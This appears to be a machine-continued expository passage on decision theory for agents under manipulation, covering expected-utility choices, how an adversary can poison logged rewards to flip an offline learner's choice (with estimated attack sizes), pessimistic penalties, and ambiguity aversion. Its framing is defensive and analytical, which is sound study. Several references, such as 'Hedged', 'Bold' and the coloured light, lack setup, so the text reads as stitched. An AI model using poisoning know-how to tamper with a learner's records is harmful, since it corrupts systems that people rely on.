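Whether an outsider can control the order in which an agent receives offers and information matters more to the agent's designer than the dispute over what counts as rational. If an outsider has that control, an agent that neither looks ahead nor commits to a plan is unsafe. Looking ahead prevents the certain loss, but the agent will then pay to avoid information, which gives the outsider a new way to make money. Commitment removes both problems if the original plan covers everything that might happen.

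### The same pressure on an expected-utility agent

An agent that maximises expected utility with a single probability distribution avoids these reversals. It would pay for at most one of the two swaps, and it would ignore the coloured light unless it had reason to think the colours were informative. Its choices depend only on what is still possible, and they match its earlier plans.

False data can still make expected utility choose the wrong action. If the machine really failed on 50 days in 1,000, expected utility would pick Hedged, but hiding 14 of the failures would make it pick Bold. Attacks are also easier on actions that appear rarely in the log. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) measures the size of an attack as the total change an adversary makes to the recorded rewards. By that measure, making Bold look worse than Hedged takes about 11,300 points of changes if the log contains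 1,000 typical Bold days. In the log with 16 Bold days, it takes about 310 points, and a single false failure changes the rewards by more than that.

Removing the penalty would not protect the learner with 16 Bold days, because it would then choose Bold even if nobody interfered. With the penalty, it chooses Bold only if an adversary tampers with its records, though changing one record is enough.

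The unpenalised learner may be the safer choice when the log has plenty of data on every action. Zhang and colleagues prove that outlier-resistant regression is then enough, without a penalty or knowledge of ε, and that the remaining loss is proportional to ε. The loss they guarantee for the penalised version, which can cope with gaps in the log, is proportional to √ε. If 1 per cent of the records are false, ε is 0.01 and √ε is 0.1, though both are also multiplied by other factors.

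The experiments do not show which kind of learner is more vulnerable. Yang and colleagues compared pessimistic learners with imitators and with methods between the two, but not with a learner that simply maximises its estimates. Their test of using the lower of two estimates is the closest to that comparison, and its result depended on which part of the data was false.

Al-Najjar and Weinstein accept that avoiding ambiguous bets is rational when an opponent can manipulate the odds. If the person who takes the other side of the bet also fills the urn, they can leave out the red balls after the agent bets on red, so the minimum expected value of zero is the correct value for the bet. If nobody can influence the urn, Al-Najjar and Weinstein regard this caution as a mistake. An operator can make this distinction separately for each input. For example, the agent could allow for the worst case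 in failure reports that anyone can submit, but use an ordinary estimate for the rate of failures in the repair invoices.
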